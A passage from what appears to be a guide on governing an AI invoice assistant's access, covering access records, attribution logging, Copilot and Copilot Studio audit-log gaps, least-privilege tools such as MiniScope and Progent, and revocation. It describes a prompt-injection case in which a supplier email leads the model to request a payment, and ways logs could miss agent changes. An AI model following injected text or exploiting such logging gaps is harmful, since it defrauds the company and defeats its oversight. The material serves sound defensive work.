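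Logs don't replace the record either. Microsoft warns that an investigation can stall even with complete logs, because they may record which tool an agent called but not who authorized the action or whether it was part of the agent's job. Microsoft describes no actual investigations, but this could easily happen with the invoice assistant. The document store's log lists the finance manager as the reader of every file, so an investigator with only the log would start by questioning the manager.

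### The fields and the reasons for them

The record starts with an owner and a sponsor. The owner can change the assistant or switch it off, and is the person to call when something goes wrong. The sponsor is a manager who decides whether the company still needs the assistant. Having two people is better because someone is still responsible for the assistant when one of them leaves, and because the person who built it shouldn't be the only judge of whether to keep it.

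The purpose should be narrow enough to rule something out. "Supports the finance team" would justify almost any permission. "Answers clerks' questions about supplier invoices" gives a reviewer a reason to ask why the assistant can create payments. A written purpose also makes it easier to notice when the job has grown. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than the fixes require without reconsidering the role.

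The next field lists who can prompt the deployment. This includes people who can type a question and outsiders whose text it reads, such as suppliers who email the clerks. The outsiders are easy to forget because they have no accounts.

Each connection to another system needs its own entry that records the credential type and the source of its authority. Microsoft finds that teams often can't say whether an agent uses its own identity, a user's delegated access, or a mix. The invoice assistant uses a mix, so a single entry for the whole deployment would be wrong.

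The record should list the actions and data that each credential allows, and separately list those that the tool allows, because a developer can expand what a tool allows without a new grant of access.

The record needs a field for data copies (search indexes, memories, saved answers and models trained on company documents) because restricting access to the original document may not restrict access to the copy. For each copy, the record should state who can access it and when permission changes were last applied to it. Another field lists the agents that the deployment can call and those that can call it, since either could give someone a new route to the data.

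The record then gives the effective access and the access gain for a typical user and for the user with the least access of their own. It includes these because a busy manager approving the assistant won't calculate them from the entries for the connections.

The entry should list an expiry date for each grant of access. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no way of expiring becomes permanent in practice, and recommends keeping the agent's identity stable while putting time limits on roles, tokens and approvals. The entry should also name the system that will enforce each date, because recording a date doesn't end access.

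The record of each approval should include the approver's name, the date and a description of what they approved. Someone who approved an invoice lookup tool in March hasn't approved the payment tool a developer added in June.

The last field is the date and method of the latest check, such as "read the settings page" or "tested with a clerk's account." These are very different checks, and a reader who sees only a date can't tell which one took place.

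### The invoice assistant's record

The following record describes the invoice assistant before any repairs, with the payment tool connected. It also covers the invoice reader, which here receives the text of each invoice from the assistant's program and has no credentials of its own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Finance manager |
| Sponsor | Finance director |
| Purpose | Answer clerks' questions about supplier invoices and late payments |
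| People who can prompt it | 30 accounts clerks, one of them a temporary worker, and the finance manager |
| Outsiders whose text it reads | Anyone who emails a clerk; suppliers whose documents are in the document store |
| Connections | Mail, database, payments and documents (details in the next table) |
| Data copies | One memory of past conversations, shared by everyone who uses the assistant. No search index, saved answers or fine-tuned model |
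| Agents it can call | Invoice reader |
| Agents that can call it | None |
| Effective access for a typical clerk | Read the clerk's own mail, 50,000 invoices and 10,000 files; create payments |
| Access gain for that clerk | 48,000 invoices, 8,500 files and the ability to create payments |
| Access gain for the temporary worker | 50,000 invoices, 10,000 files and the ability to create payments |
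| Approvals | Each clerk approved the mail connection at first sign-in. No approval found for the other three |
| Last check | 30 November 2026. Decoded a mail token, read the tool settings and listed the service account's rights in the database. Did not test the payment tool |

The connections differ too much to fit in one row:

| Tool | Credential and its source of authority | What the credential allows | What the tool allows | Expiry |
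|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Delegated token, limited by the signed-in clerk's permissions | Read that clerk's mail | Search and read | Token lasts one hour; the clerk's approval has no end date |
| Database | Password of a service account that the IT department created for an older payments program | Read 50,000 invoices; create payments | Any query the model writes | None |
| Payments | The same service account | The same | Create a payment | None |
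| Documents | The finance manager's saved login | Everything the manager may do with 10,000 files | Search and read | When the manager's account closes |

Several problems are easier to see in this form. The assistant can create payments, though that isn't part of its purpose and nobody approved it. The database and payment tools share an account with an older program, so disabling the account to stop the assistant's payments would also stop invoice lookups and possibly the older program. The shared memory could leak information between users even if every connection were set up correctly.

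An entry of "none" should mean that somebody checked and found nothing. If nobody has checked, "not known" is more useful than a blank, which a reader may take to mean "none". The record should also list where each credential is stored, but never the credential itself. Even without credentials, the record would help a thief decide which account to steal first, so the company should limit who can read it.

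### Entries that are harmless apart

A reviewer who approves a record one field at a time can miss a serious problem. Suppose the company opens the invoice assistant to all 900 employees so that they can ask whether it has paid their expenses. The following table shows who could read extra files as a result, leaving aside the influence of outside text:

| People who can prompt the assistant | Document tool uses each person's own account | Document tool uses the finance manager's account |
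|---|---|---|
| Only the finance manager | Nobody gains files | Nobody gains files |
| All 900 employees | Nobody gains files | The other 899 gain access to the manager's files |

The assistant gives people access they shouldn't have only when it uses the manager's saved login, rather than each user's own permissions, and people other than the manager can use it. Different people may control these two settings, and each could approve their own in good faith.

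A program can catch this case by flagging any record in which a connection uses a personal login and someone other than the login's owner can prompt the deployment. Other combinations are harder to express as a rule. Microsoft describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can combine data from all four and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole, so Microsoft recommends tools that analyse permissions in aggregate. A person should also read the whole record before approving it.

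### Collecting the facts

The person who built a deployment can explain its purpose well but is a poor source for its permissions, which may have changed since then. A reviewer can find most of the permissions in five places.

The identity provider holds the grants that users and administrators have approved. The reviewer needs the delegated and app-only permissions, the person who approved each one, and the agent's group memberships. These may be in several places. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which describes a preview product for managing agents, explains that administrators can set permissions on an agent's template, on the individual agent, and on the agent's own user account. That account can have its own mailbox and file storage, and administrators can add it to groups as they can an employee's account. A reviewer who checked only the individual agent would miss access from the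 template and the groups.

For an agent that runs in a cloud service, the reviewer also needs to know which roles it runs under, including any that an administrator granted to every agent in a project or organisation. Those shared roles may not appear in the agent's own settings.

The third source is the secret store, where programs keep passwords and keys. The reviewer lists every secret the assistant's program can fetch and finds out which account each one opens. If the agent can run code, its effective access includes all of these accounts, even those no tool uses. Settings files may also contain passwords, so checking the secret store alone isn't enough.

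Tool configurations show which actions the model can request and whose credentials are used to carry them out. If the tools come from an MCP server, the assistant's program can fetch the server's current list of tools. Saving this list with the record makes it easy to notice later if the server has added a tool.

Finally, the reviewer can decode a token that the assistant is actually using:

1. The reviewer signs in to the assistant with a test account that has a clerk's permissions, and asks a question that requires the mail tool.
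2. The developer captures the token that the assistant's program sends to the mail system.
3. The reviewer decodes it on a company computer. Pasting it into a public website would be dangerous, because a stranger might be able to use it until it expires.
4. The reviewer copies the user, the actor, the intended recipient, the permissions and the expiry time into the record, then deletes the token.

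In Microsoft Entra ID tokens, the `scp` claim lists delegated permissions and the `roles` claim lists app-only permissions. Checking these claims matters most for agents made from a template, because a record based only on Entra's admin centre would omit the permissions they inherit.

A decoded token is also an incomplete record of access. It covers one system, so the reviewer needs a token for each. It contains the scopes but not the clerk's permissions in the mail system. Some tokens are random strings that only the authorization server can interpret. A database password contains no permissions, so the reviewer has to query the database to find out what the service account may do.

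These methods work for deployments the company knows about. An assistant an employee installed on a laptop may have no entry in the identity provider, as NIST's warning about central registers of agents suggests. The company can look for applications employees have recently connected to their accounts, but an agent that uses a saved password will look like the employee.

### Changes that require an update

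Somebody should update the record whenever one of the following happens:

- A developer adds a tool or gives an existing tool a new action.
- An administrator changes a grant, role or group that the deployment depends on, including one on its template.
- The owner of a stored credential changes jobs or leaves.
- More people can prompt the deployment, or it starts to read text from a new outside source.
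- The deployment starts to keep a new copy of data, such as a search index.
- It can call another agent, or another agent can call it.
- Its purpose changes.
- A grant or approval expires.

A small change can have a large effect on access, as in the earlier example where letting the document tool save files opened a path to the payroll records. After such a change, somebody has to recalculate the effective access as well as update the list of tools.

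Microsoft recommends requiring re-approval when an agent's workflow changes materially. Requiring it for every update would be a mistake, because people would put off recording small changes. Updating the record is enough when the company narrows a scope, but somebody with authority over the data should first approve any change that widens a scope or the group of users.

Switching to a newer model doesn't change any permissions, so the access fields can stay as they are. But the new model may use those permissions differently, which is a reason to test the assistant again.

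People can change an assistant's access without realising it. When the finance manager joins the redundancy committee, the administrator who shares the committee's folder with them has no reason to think about the invoice assistant. The company therefore needs to be able to search its records by account as well as by deployment. A search for the finance manager's account would find the document tool, and the personnel department could run the same kind of search whenever somebody changes jobs or leaves.

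### Existing standards and formats

No standard yet requires all of these fields for an AI deployment, but several cover some of them.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its account management control, AC-2, requires an organisation to assign account managers, specify each account's authorised users and privileges, approve new accounts before they are created, and review all accounts regularly. It must also tell the account manager when a user leaves or changes jobs. The least privilege control, AC-6, allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks.

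Together these controls cover much of the access record, but AC-2 is organised by account, and the invoice assistant has no account. An auditor could find the service account, the finance manager's account and all thirty clerks' accounts in good order without learning that one assistant connects them. Neither control requires a record of the access gain or the copies of data that an assistant keeps.

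NIST plans to adapt the catalogue for AI through overlays, which customise the controls for a particular technology, for example by modifying a control or adding guidance (NIST, *COSAiS Use Cases*). In January, NIST (2026) set out a series of five reports, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, is to cover single agents and groups of agents. It also published an outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In the outline, least privilege means finding and authorizing the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". This covers more than people's accounts, but the proposed format describes controls rather than deployments, so it has no place to record an assistant's owner or connections.

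The overlays are late, and a company that needs a record for its agents now can't wait for them. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and in its January outline postponed the first drafts to between April and June 2026. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only the January outline and listed agents among the proposed use cases. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so documents about it now exist under both names. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

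A separate NIST project deals with agents' identities. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that metadata should be fixed or change with each task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorized. A summary of the comments is available in the project's online resource hub, according to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST is still taking comments, now without a fixed deadline. On 27 October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series.

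The concept paper's areas of interest include linking agents to users, recording what agents do and tracking the sources of their data. These would supply several fields of an access record, but the paper doesn't propose a list of fields. The project will at first leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

Some of the demand for better records comes from companies that sell identity products. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to another NIST consultation, in which Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare were among those that asked for agents to have unique identities, limited authorization and very fast revocation. If the invoice assistant had its own identity, an auditor could find an entry for it, but the entry wouldn't show the access gain unless somebody also recorded the other accounts that the assistant uses.

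Software companies are building agent registries, which are central lists of agents and their identities. Fisher reports that many vendors now combine them with tools for managing credentials and delegated rights. A registry can supply an agent's identity, its template and its permissions in the vendor's own directory, and often its owner. It is less likely to include a database password or a login that somebody saved in a tool, and the invoice assistant gained all of its additional access through these. Booth and colleagues also suggest managing agents' identities with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. SCIM could keep registries up to date, but it doesn't authorize anything itself.

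An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its models, training data and software, with their versions and suppliers. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets. When someone finds a fault in a component, the list helps the company identify which assistants contain it. It isn't designed to record who can use an assistant or whose login the assistant has, and two assistants with identical components can have different access.

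| Format | Fields it can supply | Main fields it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 account and privilege controls | Account manager, authorized users, privileges, approvals, reviews | Links between accounts, data copies, access gain |
| NISTIR 8605D overlay | Not known until NIST publishes a draft | Not known |
| NIST's agent identity project | None required yet | All, until NIST publishes its guidance |
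| Agent registry | Identity, template, permissions in one directory, often the owner | Credentials from elsewhere, data copies, access gain |
| AI bill of materials | Model, datasets, software components, suppliers | Users, credentials, permissions, approvals, expiry |

The access record can refer to the registry for the agent's identity and to the bill of materials for its components, so the company only needs to add the connections, the copies and the access gain.

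### Keeping the record accurate

These records may soon become mere paperwork. The owner completes one to get the assistant approved, copies the answers into the next year's form, and never looks at the database again. Such a record can be worse than none, because a manager may rely on it. Convective warns that a team's document about its agent describes only what the team intends. The same warning applies to an access record that somebody writes from memory.

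The company can avoid much of this by generating the factual fields from live systems. A program could collect the grants, roles, group memberships and tool settings every night and compare them with the previous night's. Because it would need permission to read the settings of every system involved, it should have read-only access and its own access record.

The program shouldn't simply overwrite the old entries, though. If it did, the record would always be accurate and nobody would notice an unauthorized change. The company needs to keep what it approved beside what the program found:

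**unapproved access = observed access − approved access**

**unneeded approvals = approved access − observed access**

For the invoice assistant, the first set would include the ability to create payments, which the sponsor should decide on. The second set is less urgent, but someone could use an old approval to restore access the assistant no longer needs.

A program can't fill in everything, so somebody still has to write the purpose, choose the sponsor and decide whether thirty people should be able to read the manager's files. These entries change less often than grants do, so they take less work to keep current.

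Generated entries can also be wrong, for example if the program misses a connection, so the company should test a sample. A tester with a clerk's permissions can ask the assistant for an invoice that the clerk may not read. If the assistant returns it, a record that gives the clerk's gain as zero is wrong. If it doesn't, the model may have declined the request, so the tester should send the same request through the tool without the model and see whether the database or the program refuses it.

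A small random sample will usually reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction *p* of a company's many records is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If one record in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong record. If only one in fifty is wrong, the chance falls to about 33%. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that there are no rare errors, so the company should check every deployment that can make payments.

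Nobody appears to have published a study of whether companies that keep access records have fewer incidents. Such a study would be difficult because companies that keep good records probably also limit permissions more carefully. The case for records rests on reasoning and on incidents like the Drift theft, in which a company had to know what it had connected before it could work out what the thief might have read. A record would plausibly shorten that work, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft unless somebody had read it earlier and disconnected an account that Drift didn't need.

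## Checking logs, reviewing grants and withdrawing access

The access record lists what the invoice assistant can do. After an incident, the company also needs to know what the assistant did, who asked for it and whose authority it used. Working this out from logs is called attribution, and it often fails because each system logs only its own part of an event.

### What a log entry needs

Every system that handles a request should log the time and these eight items:

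- **Requester:** the person whose question or scheduled task started the work.
- **Agent:** the deployment that made the request.
- **Credential:** an identifier for the token or account, but never the secret itself.
- **Delegation chain:** each person and agent that passed authority on.
- **Action:** the operation and its details, such as the amount of a payment.
- **Resource:** the file, record or account that the action affects.
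- **Decision:** whether the system allowed the request, and under which rule.
- **Request identifier:** a number that every system copies into its entries for the same event.

Microsoft calls the last item a correlation ID and recommends that it link the agent's program, the tool call and the system that finally acts. Surapani and colleagues would also log what each tool returned, since the output may have influenced the agent's next step. But such a log can contain personal data and confidential documents, so attackers may want to steal it. The company can reduce this risk by logging an email's reference number instead of its text.

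Some companies log only the model's answers. Microsoft warns that such a log looks like an audit trail but is "useless for forensics". A clerk might learn from the invoice assistant's answer that a payment went out, but not which account made it.

### One refused payment in three logs

Suppose the company has changed the payment tool to use a delegated token that identifies both the clerk and the assistant. A clerk who is allowed to create payments asks the assistant to summarize an email from the printing firm. The email gives a new bank account, and after reading it the model calls the payment tool. The payments system rejects the payment because the account isn't in the company's approved supplier records.

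| Field | Assistant's program | Authorization server | Payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:02 | 10:14:03 | 10:14:04 |
| Request identifier | 8841 | 8841 | 8841 |
| Requester | clerk-22 | clerk-22 | clerk-22 |
| Agent | invoice-assistant | invoice-assistant | invoice-assistant |
| Credential | Clerk's sign-in session | New token T-507 | Token T-507 |
| Delegation chain | clerk-22 → invoice-assistant | clerk-22 → invoice-assistant | clerk-22 → invoice-assistant |
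| Action | Clerk asked for a summary of email 2206; model then requested a £4,000 payment | Issue a token for creating payments | Create a £4,000 payment |
| Resource | Email 2206; printing firm | Payments system | Printing firm's supplier account |
| Decision | Request sent | Allowed | Refused: unknown bank account |

An investigator who searches for 8841 can see that the clerk asked only for a summary and that the model requested the payment after reading the email. The company therefore has no reason to accuse the clerk. It does have good reason to call the printing firm, although the record doesn't prove that the email caused the request.

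Suppose the payment tool still uses the old service account. The authorization server has no entry, because the program signs in with a stored password. The assistant's program saved the conversation without a request identifier. The payments system logged only that the service account tried to create a £4,000 payment at 10:14:04 and was refused.

| Question | Full entries | Service account only |
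|---|---|---|
| Who started the work? | clerk-22 | Any user of the assistant, or someone using the older payments program |
| Which program made the request? | The invoice assistant | The assistant or the older program |
| What came just before it? | The model read email 2206 | Not known |
| What can the company switch off? | The assistant's permission to create payments | The whole account, which also stops the older program |

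The investigator could compare the times in the two logs, but this would fail if several clerks were using the assistant at that moment or the systems' clocks were not synchronized. There might also have been no sign of a problem until the money was gone. The service account has the right to create payments, so the payments system would have allowed the request if the clerk's lack of that right had been the only reason to refuse it.

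Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for valid requests that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these more dangerous than requests with no valid credential, because the valid ones look legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

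### What tamper-evident logs can prove

Someone who takes control of an agent may also try to erase the evidence. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function, H, turns text into a short code, and nobody can practically find a different text with the same code. The log calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

**codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

If somebody alters the record of the refused payment, its code changes, and so does every later code. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change.

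The chain can show that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was accurate or that the system logged everything. It would preserve even an incomplete entry, such as one that identified only the service account.

Signatures have a similar limit. They can prove that the holder of a particular key approved a delegation but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, not that a person intended its effects. The token in the example is genuine, although clerk-22 never wanted to pay anyone. Asking the clerk to confirm the payment would fix this, but more cryptography wouldn't.

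### Events missing from Microsoft's logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is supposed to log the files it reads for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that it sometimes didn't. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the entry was missing when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without including a link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to search the company's files without creating the usual log entries.

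Korman found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, which suggests that ordinary users also caused gaps without meaning to. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, but told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers. A company that used Copilot before the fix may have an incomplete log without knowing it. Nobody has published the number of missing entries.

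Logs can also omit changes to an agent's settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that the product did not log four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and then read its data from outside the company, leaving the security team with no record of the changes or the conversations.

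Microsoft had fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two had reappeared in some tests. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Neither Pistachio nor Datadog describes anyone exploiting these gaps.

Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log for each change. A company can easily run the same test on its own assistants, and should repeat it after major updates, since a fix may not last.

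### How much companies think they can see

In the October 2026 survey that Zorz describes, 70% of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Their agents may still need approval for some actions.

In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even the 49% may be too high, because respondents may not know when their logs are unreliable. Copilot customers in July 2025, for example, would have had no reason to doubt theirs. Three in four respondents had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported each of three events: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, reaching data it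 shouldn't have seen, and taking an unapproved action.

Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems, told Zorz that organisations put off setting limits until they understand an agent better, and "that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is consistent with the fact that 62% of respondents said they had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place.

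### Testing the access record

The best test of whether an assistant respects its users' permissions is to ask it the same question from two accounts. A tester adds an invoice from an invented supplier to the finance database and sets up two test accounts, one with the finance manager's permissions and one with the temporary worker's. Only the first may read the invoice. The tester asks about the supplier from the restricted account, then from the manager's, then from the restricted account again:

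| Restricted account, first time | Manager's account | Restricted account, second time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | Finds the invoice | Finds nothing | The assistant applies each user's permissions |
| Finds the invoice | Finds the invoice | Finds the invoice | A connection uses somebody else's access |
| Finds nothing | Finds the invoice | Finds the invoice | Shared memory or a saved answer passed it on |

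The supplier doesn't exist, so the answer can't have come from another document. Because the model's answers vary, the tester should repeat the test and compare both what the tools returned and what the model wrote.

Testers should also decode new tokens regularly, because an administrator may have added a scope since the last check. They can then try using each token in ways that should fail. For example, the payments system should reject the assistant's mail token, and the mail system should reject that token after it expires.

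Comparing grants with use can reveal access that the company may be able to remove:

**unused access = granted access − used access**

For an assistant with a fixed set of tools, it is better to compare the grants with what the tools need than with logged use, which depends on what people happened to ask. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) did this for the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six with more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra ones included changing and deleting email, although the connector offered only to read it. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional permission to change and delete files, which went beyond its stated purpose. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025.

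Programs can check many settings automatically. Maester's *AI agents should avoid using author (maker) authentication for tools* describes a test that flags Copilot Studio agents whose tools use the builder's credentials. The test would flag the invoice assistant's document tool if the company had built the assistant in Copilot Studio. Its severity is fixed at "medium" whatever the builder can open, so somebody still has to notice that this builder can open the redundancy committee's folder.

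Correct settings also don't guarantee a check on each call. The agent frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) have no such check by default.

### Why an access review misses escalation

Many companies review access once or twice a year. A manager receives a list of who holds each permission and confirms that they still need it. Here is what such a review might find for the permission to create payments:

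| Holder | Does the holder need it? | Who can prompt the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Two payment managers | Yes, for their jobs | Not applicable |
| Service account | Yes, for the older payments program | Thirty clerks and the finance manager, through the assistant; suppliers whose text it reads |

An ordinary review has only the first two columns, and every answer in them is correct. The manager would approve both rows without learning that dozens of other people might be able to cause a payment. A review of the clerks' accounts wouldn't reveal this either, because the clerks don't hold the permission.

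The reviewer needs a longer list for each permission:

**people who may be able to cause an action = people with permission ∪ people who can prompt a deployment that has permission**

If the company keeps access records, a program can build this list from the fields that record effective access and who can prompt each deployment. Without these records, the reviewer has to find every program that uses the service account and then everyone who uses those programs. The reviewer should start with payments, changes to other people's access and the most sensitive data, because building the list for every permission would take too long.

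Parisel recommends analysing several agents' combined permissions at the design stage. This analysis can also show where a company needs approval steps or checks on individual calls.

### Reducing access for each task

An assistant that handles many kinds of request needs different permissions for each, so a single fixed set will usually grant more than any one request needs. Excess access is normal in automation. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

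MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, starts with no permissions and adds them as tasks require:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it wants to make.
2. A program outside the model finds the least powerful set of OAuth scopes that covers every call.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, the program asks, and the user can allow them once or always.
4. The program checks each call against the granted scopes. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

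The second step is an optimisation problem. The program chooses a set of scopes, S, that minimises

**total cost of the scopes in S, provided that S allows every planned call**

where a scope that allows more operations counts as broader. In tests on ten real applications, this added 1–6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. The best commercial models of 2025 found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and doing so could take longer than the task itself.

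The main drawback for users is interruption. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. At those rates, a clerk who makes 20 requests a day would see roughly 4 to 12 prompts. A language model generated the simulated users and their requests, so real clerks might see more or fewer.

MiniScope can be only as precise as the available scopes, so permission to send messages still wouldn't limit who receives them. There may also be more than one minimal set of scopes. Suppose a task could use either read access to all mail or permission to read and move messages in one folder. Neither includes the other, so somebody has to decide which is less dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to settle such choices.

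Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the details of each call as well as the choice of tool. A rule could let the invoice assistant pay only the printing firm, and no more than £400. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program called an SMT solver, which can prove whether one set of rules allows anything that another doesn't, then compares the new rules with the old. It applies a change automatically only if:

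**calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules**

Any other change needs approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes did.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text meant to misdirect an agent, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved harmful tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

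These figures come from tests in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. The researchers meant this to represent a careless user, but it meant the solver blocked nothing. The improvement came from the language model writing good rules, not from the guarantee that access can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, but an assistant that can't gain access partway through a task may be unable to finish it if it learns the steps along the way.

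The guarantee therefore depends on people refusing bad requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's prompts. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate doesn't prove the users were careless, but it provides little evidence that they would have noticed a bad one.

Another design calculates an agent's permissions when somebody assigns it a task, using its role, company policy and the task itself. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible but not yet ready for deployment. The design's main advantage is that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit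 authorisation for wider access, so that agents don't inherit it from the permissions they received at deployment.

### Rare but necessary tasks

An assistant may still need a permission it hasn't used recently. For example, a company may need its assistant to cancel a batch of payments only when a bank reports fraud. If that happens about once a year, at no predictable time, there is roughly a 75% chance that a 90-day log will contain no cancellations. Even if it happens four times a year on average, the chance is about 37%. If the company removed the permission because the log showed no use, it would discover the problem in the middle of an emergency.

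Nor does recent use prove need, since agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires.

Before removing a permission, the reviewer should ask the assistant's owner whether it is needed for yearly tasks or emergencies. The company could remove the standing permission to cancel payments, for example, but let a named manager restore it for an hour. The manager should practise restoring it before it is needed.

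### Expiry and delay

An agent may keep access for too long even when every action it takes is authorised. *CreepScope* (2026) treats the authorisation of each call and least privilege over an agent's whole life as different properties. If the invoice assistant gets permission to make one payment and keeps it for a month, later payments may pass the system's checks even though the permission was meant only for the first.

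Parkinson and colleagues propose making extra access temporary by default. An agent would start with a small baseline and could temporarily add permissions from a range that its owner has approved. Each addition would expire automatically and use up part of a budget, with more powerful permissions using more. The amount used would also rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data and being able to change or send things. This amount is multiplied by 1.5 when the agent has one of these three properties and by 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third.

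This design would stop the invoice assistant from reading a supplier's email, looking up confidential invoices and making a payment all in one session. It would be safer, but the company would have to handle the payment separately. The researchers have only proposed the design and haven't tested how well it works.

Withdrawing access early can take longer than administrators expect. Besides the time left on a token, they have to allow for actions that a system has already approved and that are still waiting in a queue:

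**longest delay = time left on the token + longest wait in the queue**

If the company withdraws the assistant's right to pay while a token has an hour left, the assistant could still use the token just before it expires to add a payment to a batch that runs ten hours later. Money could therefore leave the company 11 hours after the withdrawal.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. For example, a payment approved under version 41 would carry that number. If the agent's authority had since changed to version 42, the system would reject the payment just before making it, or authorise it again from the beginning. This works only if the last system to handle the payment checks the number. Shajari tested the proposal with a simulated stockbroker, so the results don't show how easily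 a company could add the check to a real payments system.

### Agents that outlive their supervisor or owner

An agent may have passed work to other agents before the company switches it off. If the invoice assistant has asked the invoice reader to read 5,000 invoices overnight, and the reader has its own token, disabling the assistant may not stop the reader. Surapani and colleagues list the automatic withdrawal of access from sub-agents, stored data and waiting calls as an unsolved problem. A broker such as Dantuluri and Sundi's can revoke every token derived from the assistant's, but only for agents that use the broker. Otherwise, somebody has to search the logs for the assistant's request identifiers and stop each task they find.

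This is harder still when another company runs the sub-agent. Reid and colleagues point out that once an organisation shares a system with others, it can no longer control all of it alone. The companies should therefore agree in advance whom to contact and how quickly each will stop a task.

An agent can also remain in use after its owner leaves the organization. If the finance manager leaves, the database and payment tools will keep working through the service account. There may then be nobody who is responsible for the assistant or knows why it has those permissions. Nandakumara's rule is that an agent shouldn't be in production if you can't name its owner.

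When a search of the access records shows that a deployment's owner is leaving, the company can give the sponsor a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to appoint a new owner. If nobody takes over, the company should suspend the assistant before deleting it, because complaints will show who still depends on it.

Microsoft recommends practising withdrawal in the same way as testing any other feature. For the invoice assistant, a team could do this in a test copy of the company's systems:

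1. Start a long task that uses the invoice reader, and put a payment in the queue.
2. Disable the assistant and revoke its tokens.
3. Find the last successful request in each system's log and calculate the delay.
4. Change the service account's password and confirm that the old one no longer works.
5. List everything else that stopped, such as the older payments program.

The last step will probably be the most informative for the invoice assistant. Microsoft warns that when agents share secrets, withdrawing access is slow and incomplete. A company is also less likely to withdraw access quickly in an emergency if that would stop its ordinary payments.

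### Logging under the EU AI Act

Surapani and colleagues explain that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can trace what happened. Providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, must keep the logs and make them available to authorities. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. A company that builds a high-risk assistant for its own use could have both sets of duties.

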